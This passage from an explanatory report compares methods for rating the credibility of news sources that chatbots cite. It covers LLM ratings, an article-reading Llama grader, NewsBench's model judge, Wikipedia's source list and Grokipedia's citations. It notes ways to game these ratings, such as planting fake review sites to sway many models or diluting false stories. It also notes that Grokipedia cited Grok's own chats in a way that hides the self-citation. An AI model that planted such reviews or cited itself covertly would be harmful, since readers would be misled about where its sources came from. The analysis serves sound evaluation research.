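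Asking a model to rate the site beforehand raised the correlation with PC1 to 0.09. The correlation with the model's own rating was 0.46, so the models did use their ratings when asked to give them, but those ratings were often wrong. The test used isolated claims about numbers, and a full search system might behave differently.

In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 60 sites. Half were entirely new, and the other half were well known but represented only by recent articles. The model had to place each site in MBFC's low, medium or high credibility group using only what it had learned in training. It was right 56% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

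Their own program grades a site from its articles, without being given the site's name. The model Llama 3.3 checks each article against Google results and looks for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. Recent articles count more. A short series of yes-or-no rules then converts the results into a grade. Another program derived these rules from MBFC's ratings of other sites. The grade was right for 55 of the 60 sites, or 92%.

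Reading articles probably explains only part of that improvement. In a related test on the wider set of sites, GPT-5.5 read up to five articles per site and was right only 59% of the time. The program had also learned from MBFC's ratings where the line between "medium" and "high" falls, while GPT-5.5 had no such examples.

The program also needs enough articles from each site. It rated Fox News as highly credible, while MBFC rated it "low", because the data contained only one Fox article, which was accurate. In the main test, it made no mistakes on sites with eight or more articles. A propagandist could exploit the method by mixing a few false stories with many accurate news agency reports, because the grade depends on the proportion of articles with problems.

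### When models grade other models' sources

Using one model to grade another's sources can hide the mistakes they share. Suppose a chatbot misclassifies a propaganda site as a respected newspaper and so cites it. A similar model grading the citation will probably make the same mistake and give the site a good mark. The score would then measure whether the two models agree, and more agreement would look like better sourcing.

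This problem appears serious in Yang and Menczer's figures. If two models' ratings each have a correlation of 0.50 with the experts' ratings and differ from them in unrelated ways, the correlation between the two models should be about 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. The actual average was 0.79. The models therefore differ from the experts in much the same ways, even when different companies built them, so using a judge from a rival company only partly solves the problem. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models are similar because they learned from many of the same descriptions of publishers. They also warn that someone could influence many models at once by creating fake websites that review news sources.

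This is less of a problem when NewsBench grades sources. Classifying a page as a government record or a blog post depends less on a model's opinions than rating its credibility does, and the researchers tested the judge against human experts. GPT-5.5 also finished third on sources, even though another GPT model was the judge.

Its test of factual accuracy is more worrying because the judge combines GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 came first by almost 16 percentage points. A model that checks its own claims may accept its own mistakes, although this judge can search the web and GPT-5.5 may be the most accurate of the four. The judge also tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted. Repeating the test with a judge from another company would show how much of the lead depends on the choice of judge.

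People can check a sample of the judgements, but they also find some cases difficult. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), which used language models to help sort an AI-written encyclopedia's sources, found that human reviewers agreed much less often on the citations the models had disagreed about.

### Wikipedia's list

Volunteers can rate publishers instead of companies or models. Since 2018, editors of the English Wikipedia have kept a "perennial sources list" of publishers whose reliability they often debate. Its main categories are "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable", "deprecated" and "blacklisted". The debates are public, so anyone can read why a site received its rating.

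A rating can also vary by subject or date, unlike a single score for a whole site. Editors treat Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science, but not on other subjects. The technology site CNET has a separate rating for each of three periods. The lowest applies from November 2022, when CNET began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. Conservative critics make the same complaint about Wikipedia's list as about NewsGuard, and critics also object that it isn't clear who the volunteers are or how Wikipedia vets them.

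Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, applied the list to AI-written text. They compared 883,858 articles from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the Grok model and launched by Elon Musk in October 2025, with the Wikipedia articles of the same name.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable, share of all citations | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable, share of all citations | 2.9% | 5.4% |
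| Blacklisted, share of all citations | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The list contains only 880 domains, so these three categories cover 16% of Wikipedia's citations and 13% of Grokipedia's. Of the covered citations, 19% of Wikipedia's and 42% of Grokipedia's went to unreliable or blacklisted sites. Grokipedia's articles are longer and have about twice as many citations, which partly explains the ninefold difference in the last row.

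The comparison also favours Wikipedia, whose editors wrote the list and discourage each other from citing its lowest-rated sites. This bias is milder than that of testing NewsGuard's chatbot with NewsGuard's ratings. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with PC1. Sites scoring at least 0.6 received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's, so Wikipedia's lead doesn't depend on its own list.

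Grokipedia also contained 1,050 links to public conversations with Grok. In one, a user asked for "dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, and the encyclopedia's article about him included a claim from Grok's reply. All these links lead to X, so someone relying on a rating of the whole site could not tell that the model was citing itself.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Coverage | Speed with a new site | Cost | Transparency | How to game it |
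|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsBench | Any cited source | Immediate | Experts first, then a model | Types public, formula secret | Imitate a better type of source |
| Links between sites | 17,057 news sites | Slow, since others must link to it | Low | Code and scores public | Buy a well-rated site |
| A model's own knowledge | Poor for obscure sites | Slow, since the model must learn about it | Very low | Origin of ratings unclear | Plant fake reviews |
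| A model that reads articles | Any site with enough articles | After about eight articles | Searches and model calls for every article | Reasons for each article | Dilute false stories with true ones |
| Wikipedia's list | 880 domains | Slow, since editors must debate it | Volunteers' time | Debates public | Organise sympathetic editors |

(The last column is mostly inference, since none of these studies tested an attack.)

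Only NewsBench's types can classify the hospitals, manufacturers and forums that make up much of what chatbots cite, but they provide the least information about whether a publisher is accurate. A researcher could use them to sort every link, look up the news sites on an existing list, and have a model read and grade articles from the unrated news sites that the chatbot cites most often. People who don't know which chatbot cited a site should then check a random sample of the model's grades, including some for sites that it rated highly.
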